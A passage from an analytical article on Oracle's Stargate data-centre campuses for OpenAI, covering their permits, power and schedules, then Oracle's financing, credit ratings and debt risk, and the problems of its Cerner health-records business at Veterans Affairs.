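The Shackelford campus, about 20 kilometers from Abilene, is the next due to open. Vantage is putting up ten buildings there on 1,200 acres and calls the project Frontier. The site will generate all its own electricity with more than 670 gas engines, which have a combined capacity of 2.58 gigawatts. That is nearly 30% more than the campus should need, presumably because a site without a grid connection needs spare engines to cover repairs and breakdowns. VoltaGrid will build and run the power plant and Energy Transfer will supply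 the gas, according to Cleanview.

Vantage said it would hand over the first building in late 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* gives August 2027 as the date that building will start running, because a state filing puts the end of construction in February 2027 and Epoch AI allows six more months for installation and testing. The other nine would follow by November 2028. Magouyrk said in September that the work was going well. Scott reported on 21 November that the site had all its permits and that Oracle expected to hand over the first racks of Vera Rubin chips within weeks. If so, Epoch AI's date for the first building looks too cautious.

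In April 2026, Epoch AI cited Michigan and a smaller site in Ohio as examples of local opposition to Stargate. Some people in Shackelford County may also object to a large gas plant, but the permits there have caused Oracle far less trouble than those in New Mexico.

### Project Jupiter, New Mexico

Project Jupiter, near Santa Teresa on the Mexican border, is the largest of the five campuses. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, and Converge Digest puts its value at about $165 billion. It will not connect to the grid. The first design used gas turbines and diesel generators, but in June 2026 Oracle said it had applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells instead (Lopez, 2026, *Oracle changes power plan for Project Jupiter data center to lower emissions*).

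Fuel cells make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction. Because they don't burn the gas, they emit very little of the nitrogen oxides that cause smog, but they still emit carbon dioxide. The plan calls for up to 2.45 gigawatts of these cells. Before the AI boom, most of Bloom's customers were businesses that needed a few megawatts, so nobody has run a fuel cell plant close to this size.

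Opponents object mainly to the emissions. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put them at 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about twice the output of Albuquerque, the state's biggest city. In October, *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits* (Willis, 2026) gave a potential 8.8 million tons and noted that the renewable energy Oracle planned to buy might not power the site directly. The campaign group Earthworks opposes the permit, and *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (Ceballos, 2026) describes a protest outside the state Environment Department in August.

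Magouyrk told analysts that the plant would have very low emissions, but its greenhouse gas emissions would not be low. Running 2.45 gigawatts nonstop for a year would produce about 21.5 million megawatt-hours, so 8.8 million tons comes to 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, about what a modern gas power station emits. His description fits smog-forming pollution better, but state officials had questions about that too. Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reports that staff noticed that some estimated pollutant concentrations had doubled in recent modeling.

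On 16 October Oracle and its partner Yucca Growth Infrastructure proposed a revised design. Oracle's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%* puts the reduction in greenhouse gases at more than 3 million tons a year. That would leave 5.7 million to 6.6 million tons a year, depending on which of the two earlier totals is the right starting point. A permit sets a ceiling, so actual emissions may not fall by as much as permitted ones.

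Project Jupiter's air quality permit is also late. The state had scheduled a public hearing for 19 October, but on 16 October Searchlight New Mexico's *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues* (2026) reported another delay. At the end of the month, neither the Environment Department nor the hearing officer would rule on the timetable, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic.

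The gas supply is also in dispute. In March the state Land Office blocked a pipeline to the site, and environmental groups have asked federal regulators to allow more time for public comment. Cleanview thinks this could delay the project by years.

Construction has continued in the meantime. In June, satellite images showed structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The developers can keep building without an air permit for the fuel cells, but the data halls would have no electricity. The more they build before the state decides, the more money is at risk if it refuses the permit, although the finished work may also make it harder for the state to refuse.

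### Port Washington, Wisconsin

Vantage's Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, will have four buildings on 672 acres. The developers announced it as a $15 billion project. A satellite image in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* shows the first two buildings about half roofed and the third with half its foundation. Baxtel lists three of the buildings for the third quarter of 2028 and the fourth for the next quarter.

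The campus will use grid power, which avoids the air permit required in New Mexico but requires a new high-voltage line and five substations. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the power lines in eastern Wisconsin, applied to build them in September 2025, hoping to start in May 2026 and finish by December 2027. But ATC kept changing the design, and landowners organized against the route. On 6 August 2026 the state's Public Service Commission told ATC to start its six-month application again (Wisconsin Watch, *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*, 2026).

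ATC had allowed 19 months for construction. If it had refiled immediately and won approval in six months, it could have started in February 2027 and finished around September 2028. That is roughly when the first buildings are due, so there would be no room for another delay. ATC could build faster by paying overtime, which is one reason consumer advocates worry about the cost. The company first estimated the cost at more than $1.3 billion, and Schulz (2026) gives a figure of $1.7 billion in *Regulators Force Do-Over For $1.7 Billion Data Center Power Line Plan*.

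Residents also worry that they will pay for the line. Transmission companies usually spread such costs over all electricity customers, and only federal regulators, not the state, can make ATC charge them to the data center. As a stopgap, the commission ordered in May that data centers pay a minimum transmission charge based on their expected use.

Oracle has its own dispute with the commission, over a rule that requires large data center operators to provide financial guarantees based on their credit ratings. Oracle sued in July and says the rule could cost it $100 million a year (Kiefer, 2026, *Wisconsin Regulators Refuse To Loosen Data Center Rules, Oracle Files Lawsuit*). The commission wants to protect other customers from paying for equipment that a data center ordered and then couldn't afford. The local utility, We Energies, told investors that the lawsuit had not delayed the campus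 (Wisconsin Watch, 2026, *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center*), but it did so a week before the commission rejected ATC's application.

On 2 October We Energies announced that Oracle would take 10–20% of the output of the Point Beach nuclear plant, if the commission agrees. The utility says this would save its other customers about $300 million in fuel costs over five years (Kiefer 2026, *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*). Point Beach can produce about 1.2 gigawatts, so Oracle's share would be at most 240 megawatts, less than a fifth of what the campus needs. The deal doesn't replace the power line either. Oracle and Vantage have started an advertising campaign to win over Wisconsin residents.

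### Saline Township, Michigan

Related Digital is building The Barn, a campus of three single-story data centers of 550,000 square feet each, on 250 acres southwest of Detroit. DTE Energy, the local utility, will supply the power over existing lines, and the project will pay for batteries to support the supply, according to TechInformed. DTE plans to provide the full load by December 2027 but can take another year, so Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, expects the campus to be complete only at the end of 2028. The partners held a groundbreaking ceremony on 1 June 2026.

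The main recent dispute is over a tax break. Braddock (2026) reported in *Saline Township to vote on 12-year tax break* that by July the data center's estimated cost had passed $43 billion and Oracle was seeking a 12-year tax break. The township board approved it. A resident and her attorney then asked the State Tax Commission to intervene, arguing that the board had skipped required steps, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026).

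OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) promises that the project will pay for its own energy infrastructure, create 450 permanent jobs on the site and generate $1 billion in tax revenue over the life of the lease. OpenAI gave the revenue figure in June, before the township approved the tax break, so the figure may be too high.

Opponents seem unlikely to stop the project. Figueroa Nogueira (2026) reports in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* that local leaders say they have no power to keep data centers out, and that residents have struggled to get recall votes on the ballot. Michigan also looks less exposed to permit delays than Wisconsin or New Mexico because no gas plant or new power line needs approval there.

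### 850 megawatts or 8%

Oracle cites the 850 megawatts and more than 300,000 GPUs it delivered in the summer quarter. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, a very critical blog post from November, counts one of five flagship campuses running, with about 8% of planned capacity. Both can be right, because Oracle is counting what it delivered in one quarter and Dubitsky is measuring how much of the flagship plan is complete.

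Oracle's figure covers new capacity for all its AI customers at every site it uses worldwide. Abilene received 131,000 of the GPUs, or less than 44%, and the other four campuses received none, so more than half went to data centers that Dubitsky does not count.

His figure also compares what is running with everything Oracle's partners plan to build by the end of 2028, so it would be low even if every project were on time. Dividing Abilene's 618 megawatts by the 8.1 gigawatts planned for all five campuses gives 8%. If he calculated it that way, he mixed two measures of power, because the 618 megawatts cover only the computers and the 8.1 gigawatts include cooling. Counting only the computers' power in both gives about 10%, and 14% once all of Abilene is open. The correction doesn't change his main point that Oracle still has most of the work to do.

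The 850 megawatts are a better guide to Oracle's revenue over the next year, since customers already have those chips. For the OpenAI contract, the share of the five campuses that is running is more useful, because the four unfinished ones are supposed to supply the 4.5 gigawatts OpenAI has ordered.

### Testing Oracle's answer on delays

Asked about Wisconsin and New Mexico, Magouyrk said that large sites open in phases and that Oracle's plan doesn't need every one of them on time. According to Kovar, he added that Shackelford and Michigan had delivered nothing in the quarter either. He also said the troubles in Wisconsin and New Mexico would not affect Oracle's forecasts for fiscal 2027.

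Abilene supports the point about phases, since it opened over more than a year and Oracle earned money from the first buildings while Crusoe worked on the rest. But meeting the fiscal 2027 forecast would be little evidence that the other four campuses are on schedule, because that year ends in May 2027 and Epoch AI estimates that none of them will be running by then. Delays there would affect results in fiscal 2028 and 2029.

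The four unfinished campuses also spread the risk less than their number suggests, because New Mexico and Wisconsin account for a little over half of the 5.1 gigawatts of planned IT power. If New Mexico never opened, the other three would provide about 3.4 gigawatts, and Oracle would have to find another 1.1 gigawatts to meet OpenAI's full order. Oracle could probably absorb a delay of a few months at any one site, but the loss of its largest campus would be much harder to make up.

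If Shackelford's first building is earning revenue by the middle of 2027, Oracle will have shown that it can repeat Abilene with a different developer and a different kind of power plant. Project Jupiter, in New Mexico, will take longer to judge. The 131,000 GPUs that Abilene received in the summer of 2026 used roughly 270 megawatts, and at that pace Project Jupiter would take six or seven quarters to fill. To finish by the end of 2028, it would have to start receiving chips by about May 2027, with its fuel cells permitted and the pipeline carrying gas.

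## Who pays for the buildout

In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle's capital expenditure (the money it spends on chips, servers and buildings) was $28.5 billion, nearly one and a half times its revenue. Its existing business can't cover that, so lenders, shareholders, landlords, suppliers and the AI customers themselves provide the rest. The day after Ellison's talk with Verma, Oracle told investors it would need only another $20 billion from the markets before the data centers paid for themselves. The credit rating agency S&P was less confident, and had already cut Oracle's rating to one step above junk in July.

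### The years between paying and collecting

The hypothetical $6 billion contract shows how the gap arises. It brings in $50 million a month from month 12 and $100 million a month from month 18. Suppose Oracle pays $3 billion for chips and other equipment, half of it ten months after signing and half after 16 months, and spends 30% of the contract's revenue on rent, power and staff.

By month 16, Oracle has paid out nearly $2.9 billion more than it has collected. Once all the chips are running, it recovers $70 million a month, so it breaks even around month 58. If the customer stopped paying after 40 months, Oracle would be about $1.25 billion short, though it would still own the used chips.

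The contract is still profitable if the customer pays in full, leaving Oracle with $1.2 billion before interest and tax. Borrowing to cover the gap would cost roughly $350 million at 6% interest and $470 million at 8%. The two extra percentage points would use up about a tenth of that profit, which is one reason Oracle's credit rating matters.

Oracle added $317 billion to its backlog in a single summer, so it has to buy most of the chips before any of those contracts has broken even. A company that signed one such contract every few years could pay for each with the earnings from the previous one.

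### Where the money comes from

The most obvious way to fill the gap is to sell bonds. Oracle raised $43 billion from debt and $5 billion from shares in fiscal 2026. At the end of May 2026 it owed $129.5 billion in total, the last of it due in 2066. Oracle owes its bondholders interest and principal whether or not OpenAI pays Oracle.

Oracle doesn't have to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but each sale reduces existing shareholders' percentage stake in the company. According to Long, Oracle completed a $20 billion "at-the-market" program in the quarter to August, meaning it sold the shares gradually on the stock exchange at market prices.

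Leases finance the buildout much as loans do. The developer borrows to put up a building, and its lenders rely on Oracle's rent for repayment. Oracle avoids borrowing for the building itself but commits to many years of rent. Dubitsky counts $300 billion of binding leases and equipment orders, on top of about $135 billion of debt.

The price of one such loan gives some idea of how lenders see the risk. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for Project Jupiter, the New Mexico campus, had traded at about 90 cents on the dollar by mid-November. He calls that price "near distressed", though traders usually reserve "distressed" for loans below about 80 cents. The campus still lacked an air permit for its power plant, so some of the discount probably reflects problems with the project rather than Oracle's finances.

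Suppliers can deliver equipment now and accept payment later, or lend Oracle the money to buy it. Oracle says it has arranged such vendor financing, but its public statement gives no amount. Scott reports that analysts worry about circular financing, in which chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers pay for one another's expansion. NVIDIA, for example, planned to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle buys chips from NVIDIA. When the Wall Street Journal reported that NVIDIA might back off that plan, Oracle said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026).

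Customers can also prepay for the GPUs or supply their own. By June 2026, these two arrangements covered $75 billion of Oracle's large AI contracts.

If the customer in the invented contract prepaid $3 billion, Oracle would never have to borrow. It would then collect only another $3 billion over the life of the contract, and $1.8 billion of that would go to running costs. If the customer supplied the chips instead, the contract would be smaller, and the customer would bear the loss if the chips became obsolete early.

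Under both arrangements, the customer rather than Oracle has to find the money for the chips, and a developer like OpenAI has to get much of it from investors. This protects Oracle if the customer later fails, but the chips cost the same, so the AI industry as a whole needs just as much capital.

### The quarter to August 2026

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. If it is negative, the company has to use its savings or raise money elsewhere. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives the exact figures for the quarter, and Hilary Maxson, the finance chief, gave rounded versions on the earnings call.

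| | Quarter to August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $23.1 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $28.5 billion |
| Free cash flow | −$5.4 billion |
| Free cash flow without prepayments | about −$15.4 billion |

Maxson said that capital expenditure net of prepayments was $18 billion, so customers must have prepaid roughly $10 billion. Without that money, operations would have brought in about $13 billion.

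Dubitsky calls the prepayments a "dodgy cash flow trick". He argues that Oracle is borrowing from its customers, because it takes their cash now and owes them something for years afterwards. He says Oracle's own accounting treats the money as a loan, and he would leave it out of operating cash flow. His argument has some support in US accounting rules, which can require a seller to record interest on an advance payment when the payment amounts to financing.

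He is right that $23.1 billion is a poor measure of the cash the business normally produces. But a prepayment is safer for Oracle than a loan of the same size, because Oracle repays it in computing and already has the money if the customer runs into trouble. The −$15.4 billion figure is also based on the assumption that Oracle would have bought the same chips without the prepayments, when it might well have turned down some of those contracts.

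The prepayments of 2026 will reduce Oracle's cash flow in the years when Oracle expects it to be strong. When Oracle delivers computing that a customer has already paid for, it records revenue but collects no cash, and it still has to pay for rent and power.

### The plan for fiscal 2027

Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90 billion to $95 billion in fiscal 2027, up from $55.7 billion the year before. It expects customers to cover part of this, leaving it to spend no more than $70 billion of its own money. The Standard's *Oracles AI spending blows past estimates raising worries over growing debt* puts the customers' share at up to $25 billion.

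The first quarter used about 30% of the gross budget. To stay within it, Oracle has to average $20 billion to $22 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, which is less than it spent over the summer. Maxson said spending would be uneven, so one heavy quarter doesn't mean Oracle will exceed the budget. But Oracle planned to spend $50 billion in fiscal 2026 and spent over $5 billion more than that.

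Oracle said in June that it would raise about $40 billion during fiscal 2027 to pay for the buildout. The at-the-market share sale provided half. Oracle had yet to raise the other $20 billion when Ellison spoke in Las Vegas.

That looks like roughly the right amount. S&P estimated in July that the free cash flow deficit could reach $42 billion, and the first quarter was much better than that pace. But Oracle may already have received around half of the year's prepayments, in which case customers will contribute less cash in later quarters.

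### Why S&P cut the rating and stopped at BBB-

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings of BBB- or better on S&P's scale, and Baa3 or better on Moody's, count as investment grade. Many pension funds and insurers hold few or no bonds rated below investment grade.

On 9 July 2026, S&P lowered Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating. The main reason was that data center spending was using up cash faster than revenue could replace it, according to *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (Stanciuc, 2026). S&P called renting out AI computing a "no moat business", meaning that little stops competitors from taking Oracle's customers, and warned that the business's path to profit was uncertain. It expects that OpenAI could provide more than a third of Oracle's total revenue by fiscal 2028.

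S&P had also complained of "playing catch up" with Oracle's plans. After talking to the company, it raised its forecast of fiscal 2027 capital expenditure from $60 billion to $95 billion.

*S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call* (Koharki, 2026) quotes S&P's 13 July call with investors, in which S&P gave its reasons for not going further. S&P admitted that Oracle's current figures were not those of an investment-grade company. It kept Oracle investment grade because it expects the company to be "harvesting cash flow" in the third, fourth and fifth years of its AI contracts. It also gave weight to Oracle's stated aim of staying investment grade and its ability to sell more shares.

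This reasoning fits how the contracts work. Oracle now has nearly all the debt but very little of the revenue that the debt is supposed to produce. Almost any project of this kind would look bad at this stage, whether it was healthy or failing, and S&P, which called Oracle a "show me" story, can't yet tell which this one is.

S&P said the rating could come under pressure if Oracle's debt rises relative to EBITDA (profit before deducting interest, tax and the falling value of equipment) or if Oracle fails to produce positive free cash flow in 2028. Oracle forecasts positive free cash flow only from December 2027, when the second half of fiscal 2028 begins. If S&P means the whole fiscal year, Oracle could meet its forecast and still miss S&P's condition, because a first-half deficit might exceed the second-half surplus.

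Moody's rates Oracle Baa2, one step higher than S&P does, but with a negative outlook, which means a cut is more likely than usual. It confirmed the rating and outlook on 2 November, after the conference, according to *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Moody's pointed to the size of the spending, uncertainty about financing and Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. It estimates that the whole AI program, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion.

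Moody's puts Oracle's debt at more than four times EBITDA and its free cash flow for the year to August at −$35 billion. The cash flow figure is worse than Oracle's own definition would give, probably because Moody's also subtracts dividends. Oracle pays a quarterly dividend of $0.50 a share, and since it is short of cash, it is in effect raising money to pay it. Stopping the dividend could save several billion dollars a year, but Oracle lists it among its priorities.

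A downgrade to junk would raise Oracle's interest costs, and it could also worsen the terms of data center leases and force Oracle to post more collateral. Many investors would have to sell their Oracle bonds. Stanciuc reports that Oracle is the second-largest non-financial borrower in Bloomberg's index of US corporate bonds, with $117 billion outstanding. A downgrade by S&P alone might not set off the biggest wave of selling, because that index uses the middle rating of three agencies.

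### What it costs to insure Oracle's debt

Agencies change their ratings slowly, whereas the price of a credit default swap (CDS) can change every day. The buyer of a CDS pays an annual fee, and the seller makes up the loss if the borrower defaults. Traders quote the fee in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), so at 200 basis points, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs $200,000 a year.

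Koharki wrote in September that the price of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years had recently passed 200 basis points, a level it last reached in the 2008 financial crisis. Dubitsky puts the price at around 300 basis points on 12 November, up from under 60 a year earlier. In late October it was probably between 200 and 300.

Under the common assumption that bondholders would recover 40% of their money in a default, a fee of 200 basis points corresponds to about a 15% chance of default over five years, and a fee of 300 to about 22%. Both are too high as forecasts, because sellers of insurance want a profit on top of the expected loss. Some buyers also want the insurance for reasons unrelated to Oracle's financial health. A bank that has lent to several Oracle data centers may buy it to stay within its lending limits, and a hedge fund may use Oracle's CDS to bet against the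 AI boom in general.

Even so, a fivefold rise in a year is hard to attribute to these distortions. Bond yields are partly consistent with the rise. Stanciuc reported in July that the yield on Oracle's ten-year bonds was already closer to junk yields than to investment-grade yields.

### Koharki's objection to the rating

Kevin Koharki, an associate professor of accounting at Purdue University, argues that S&P's forecasts don't support its own rating. From fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2028, S&P expects Oracle's revenue to rise by 239% and its debt by 412%. Free cash flow falls by 32% over the same period and is negative from 2025 through 2027, so S&P's case depends on a forecast return to positive cash flow in 2028.

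He points out that S&P expects Oracle's interest costs to rise by 271%, much less than its debt. That would mean its average interest rate falls by about 28%, for example from 4% to 2.9%, even as investors consider it a riskier borrower. If interest costs instead rose in line with debt, they would be nearly 40% higher in 2028 than S&P expects.

This may be partly a matter of definitions. Rating agencies usually count leases as debt, but a company's reported interest can leave out much of the cost of those leases. Companies can also add interest to the cost of a building during construction, which keeps it out of interest expense for a while. Koharki doesn't address either possibility. Unless S&P publishes the calculation, his objection is a good reason to distrust S&P's interest forecast but isn't enough to determine whether Oracle should be rated junk.

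The larger disagreement between Koharki and S&P is about timing. Koharki accepts that rating agencies can give a company time to prove its business, but he thinks the forecasts have to justify the wait. S&P admits it has limited confidence in its forecasts beyond 2027, and the cash that would justify the rating arrives after that.

### Dubitsky's shortfall

Rod Dubitsky goes much further. He argued in December 2025 that Oracle might become the largest company ever to fall from investment grade to junk, and S&P's cut has brought that closer. In his November 2026 post, he says the rating is six steps too high. He also estimates how much money the AI buildout would lack if customers didn't pay everything they had promised:

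| Share of promised money that customers pay | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| 75% | $172 billion |
| 25% | $514 billion |

Between the two cases, payments fall by 50 percentage points and the shortfall grows by $342 billion. If the shortfall grows at a constant rate, each point adds $6.84 billion, which puts the promised total at about $684 billion, close to the whole backlog. At that rate, the shortfall disappears when customers pay 100%. Dubitsky's numbers therefore imply that the buildout will cost Oracle about as much as customers have promised to pay, so any missed payment would leave Oracle short by the same amount.

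The $172 billion shortfall seems to depend mostly on two assumptions, the first of which is the program's cost. Moody's puts that cost at more than $500 billion. Customers who paid 75% of $684 billion would provide $513 billion, so the shortfall would nearly vanish at Moody's minimum. But the actual cost could easily fall between $500 billion and $684 billion, because Moody's figure is a floor and may leave out the electricity and staff needed to run the sites.

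The other assumption is that Oracle saves nothing when a customer stops paying. But it could stop ordering chips for that customer and rent the existing ones to someone else, as it seems to have done without trouble in the summer of 2026. If it avoided or recovered 40 cents of every missing dollar, the shortfall in the 75% case would be $103 billion instead of $172 billion. That is still about three and a half times Oracle's adjusted operating profit of $29 billion in fiscal 2026.

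Oracle is also much more likely to collect 75% of its backlog than only 25%. OpenAI accounts for roughly 45% of the backlog. If it paid only 44% of its share and every other customer paid in full, total payments would fall to 75%. Trouble at OpenAI alone could therefore cause that shortfall, and the company would need to grow very fast to pay in full. For payments to fall to 25%, OpenAI would have to pay nothing and the other customers less than half of what they owe. That would take a collapse of the whole industry, including customers like Meta that can pay out of other profits.

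Dubitsky's estimate of Oracle's leverage has a related weakness. He puts its debt at 9.3 times EBITDA, more than double what Moody's implies. Oracle's $135 billion of debt is only 4.7 times its adjusted operating profit, and adding back depreciation to get EBITDA would lower that ratio further, so he must be counting large additional obligations, presumably leases and equipment orders. If he includes leases on data centers that haven't opened, he is comparing their full cost with earnings from only the existing ones. Leaving those leases out would also be wrong, since Oracle has to pay them whatever happens to its customers.

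The 75% case is a useful warning about what OpenAI's failure could cost, though its dollar figure is probably too high. The 25% case is not a reasonable basis for rating Oracle today.

### Oracle's answer on 28 October

Oracle held its investor day in Las Vegas the day after Ellison's predictions. *甲骨文，大涨10%* ("Oracle jumps 10%"), from the Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press, 2026), gives the fullest account of the financial plan. Under the plan, capital expenditure would peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028 and then decline. Free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029, and from then on Oracle would pay for its own growth. Most of the market had expected negative free cash flow in fiscal 2029.

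The company also promised to limit new fundraising between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2030 to $20 billion, half in debt and half in shares. Maxson called this the "final" amount for the investment cycle. The $20 billion was already part of the fiscal 2027 plan and had yet to be raised, so the new promise was to raise nothing beyond it. The shares closed up 10.7%, and Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*, credits the cap with easing investors' fears about data center spending.

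The cap excludes the $20 billion of shares that Oracle had already sold and any new bonds that replace old ones. Because it applies to money from the capital markets, it also appears to exclude vendor financing, customer prepayments and new leases. Oracle could therefore keep to the cap and still take on large new debt-like obligations by signing leases.

Oracle (2026) set a target of at least $225 billion in revenue for fiscal 2030, with an adjusted operating margin of 40% or more. Cailian Press notes that the revenue target was the same as a year earlier, although some analysts had expected an increase.

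By a rough calculation, Oracle would have to keep capital expenditure below about $56 billion in fiscal 2029 to have the $30 billion left over. Growing from $90 billion of revenue in fiscal 2027 to $225 billion in fiscal 2030 takes about 36% a year, which would put fiscal 2029 revenue at around $166 billion. A 40% margin on that is $66 billion. Adding back perhaps $40 billion of depreciation, which reduces profit but uses no cash, and subtracting $20 billion for interest and tax leaves $86 billion.

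Spending would therefore have to fall by about 40% from the level planned for fiscal 2027, or by 20% counting only Oracle's own money. Computing that customers had already paid for would lower the spending limit further. Oracle can probably cut spending that much, because it can refuse new contracts unless the customer brings the chips. It has less control over revenue. Fiscal 2029 runs from June 2028 to May 2029, and Epoch AI expects the four unfinished Stargate campuses to reach full size only around the end of 2028. If they open six months late, much of their revenue will fall outside that fiscal year.

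Oracle has met its revenue forecasts for cloud infrastructure, but it has spent and borrowed more than it said it would. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise up to $50 billion and did not expect to sell any more bonds that calendar year. In June it said again that it expected to issue no additional debt in 2026. Five days after the investor day, it announced another bond sale.

### What happened in November

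On 2 November Oracle announced that it would sell $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares. ServerNews' *Oracle исчерпала многомиллиардный лимит на привлечение заёмных средств* (2026) pointed out that this used up a limit meant to last until 2030 about a week after Oracle announced it. This is less worrying than it sounds, because Oracle had said since June that it would raise this money in fiscal 2027, and selling while the shares were up was sensible. But any further sale of bonds or shares to pay for the buildout would break Oracle's promise to stay within the limit.

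On 20 November, Oracle said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract. It described itself as the first hyperscaler, or very large cloud company, to be fully funded for the current investment cycle, and it repeated its free cash flow targets. It added that any further talks with vendors were "just additional options" and that media reports to the contrary would be wrong. The company didn't say which reports it meant, and it posted the statement one minute after the stock market closed (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

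"Fully funded" probably means that Oracle won't need to raise more money from the markets if customers pay and construction goes to plan. It can't mean that Oracle already had all the cash, because the company was still spending tens of billions of dollars a year and part of the money has to come from customers' future payments. The statement therefore doesn't answer critics whose main worry is that customers won't pay.

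News about OpenAI made that worry somewhat more pressing. Dubitsky cites reports that OpenAI had sought at least $30 billion from investors and closed the round on 6 November with $11 billion. According to the same reports, the company was valued at $1.25 trillion, so investors had not lost confidence in it. But $11 billion would cover only about two months of the average $60 billion a year it will owe Oracle.

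S&P kept Oracle at investment grade in November, again partly because of the company's commitment to that rating. By 5 December, Oracle had apparently not published its results for the quarter to 30 November. Those results will show whether its own capital expenditure is on course to stay within the $70 billion limit, which leaves about $17 billion for each of the last three quarters of fiscal 2027.

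## The health-records business

Oracle paid $28.3 billion for Cerner in 2022. It spent about as much on chips and data centers in the summer quarter of 2026. Since the purchase, Oracle has lost hospitals to its larger competitor, Epic. Members of Congress from both parties have also criticized the cost of Oracle's biggest health contract, with the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Ellison's conversation with Verma was partly a pitch for products meant to win hospitals back. Some of these products were in use by October 2026, but important parts of the clinical-trial system he described were still only planned.

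### What a hospital buys

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software a hospital uses to keep patients' records and order their care. If a doctor suspects pneumonia, she orders a chest X-ray and an antibiotic in the EHR. The software sends the X-ray order to radiology, checks the antibiotic against the patient's allergies and other drugs, and sends the prescription to the pharmacy. A nurse records each dose, and the billing office uses the same record to charge the insurer. A fault in an EHR can therefore delay or change a patient's treatment.

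The seller charges for installing the system and then, usually for many years, for its use and maintenance. The seller may also run the computers and sell extra modules, such as those for cancer care or billing.

Hospitals rarely switch records systems, because switching is expensive and risky. They have to move years of records, rebuild the links to laboratories and pharmacies, and retrain every doctor and nurse. Most see fewer patients for some weeks while the staff learn. A hospital may spend a decade using software its doctors dislike rather than replace it.

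This protects Epic's existing business as well as Oracle's, which is probably why Ellison, as Bruce reported, offered Epic's customers Oracle modules that work alongside Epic. A hospital can try one without replacing its whole system.

### Cerner and the competition with Epic

ECG Management Consultants' *Oracle Health Charts the Future of Digital Healthcare* gives the price of Oracle's Cerner acquisition as $28.3 billion. When Oracle announced the deal in December 2021, Ellison said it would give overworked medical staff easier tools they could control by voice. In 2022 he also proposed a national database that would combine the records each hospital keeps separately.

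He gave a more commercial reason on an earnings call in September 2025. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why Larry Ellison is taking on Epic* quotes him as "believing that we could solve much more of the problem because we're much bigger". Oracle also sells the software hospitals need for accounts, staff and supplies, and Epic is building its own version.

So far Epic has done better than Oracle. IntuitionLabs' *Epic vs Cerner* (2025), a software vendor's article revised in 2026, puts Epic at 42.3% of the US market for acute-care hospitals, which treat short-term illness and injury. KLAS, a research firm that surveys hospitals about their software, reported the same share for the end of 2024 and put Oracle at 22.9%, down from about 25% at the end of 2022. In 2024, Epic gained a net 176 hospitals and Oracle lost 74.

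A fall of two percentage points in two years is slow, as the cost of switching would suggest. But the count probably understates Oracle's customer losses, because a large hospital group can take two or three years to leave after it decides to. Two big Cerner customers, Intermountain Health in Utah and UPMC in Pennsylvania, chose Epic in 2023. The figures also predate Oracle's new EHR, so they don't reflect any effect it has had on those losses.

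Oracle has also won customers, many of them public bodies. In September 2025 it signed a $218 million contract with New York State for 24 psychiatric hospitals and more than 300 outpatient programs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health in the last 30 days*. On 9 November, Pennic (2026) reported in *GDIT Deploys PATH EHR Across Indian Health Service Facilities* that the contractor GDIT had begun installing a system based on Oracle's for the Indian Health Service, starting with facilities around Lawton, Oklahoma.

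### Lost orders at Veterans Affairs

VA runs about 170 medical centers. In 2018 it signed a $10 billion contract with Cerner to replace VistA, a record system VA staff had developed over decades. *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract* (Will, 2026) describes this as VA's fourth attempt at modernization in 20 years.

The first medical center, in Spokane, Washington, switched in October 2020. VA's inspector general reported in July 2022 that the new system had sent more than 11,000 orders, such as referrals to specialists, to a queue that nobody was watching. The doctors who placed them got no warning. VA's own reviewers found that this had harmed patients in 149 cases.

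In March 2024 the inspector general described a patient in Columbus, Ohio, who missed an appointment and died of an accidental overdose weeks later. Because of a scheduling fault, the system had not prompted staff to contact the patient again. Nobody can know whether a call would have prevented the death. Another report that month warned that the new system had passed faulty medication data to hospitals still using VistA, which could affect about 250,000 veterans.

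Oracle inherited the Spokane fault when it bought Cerner in June 2022, but it has been responsible for the system since then. VA stopped installing the software in 2023 and renegotiated the contract. Except at one hospital near Chicago that it shares with the military, VA didn't resume installations until 2026.

### The restart

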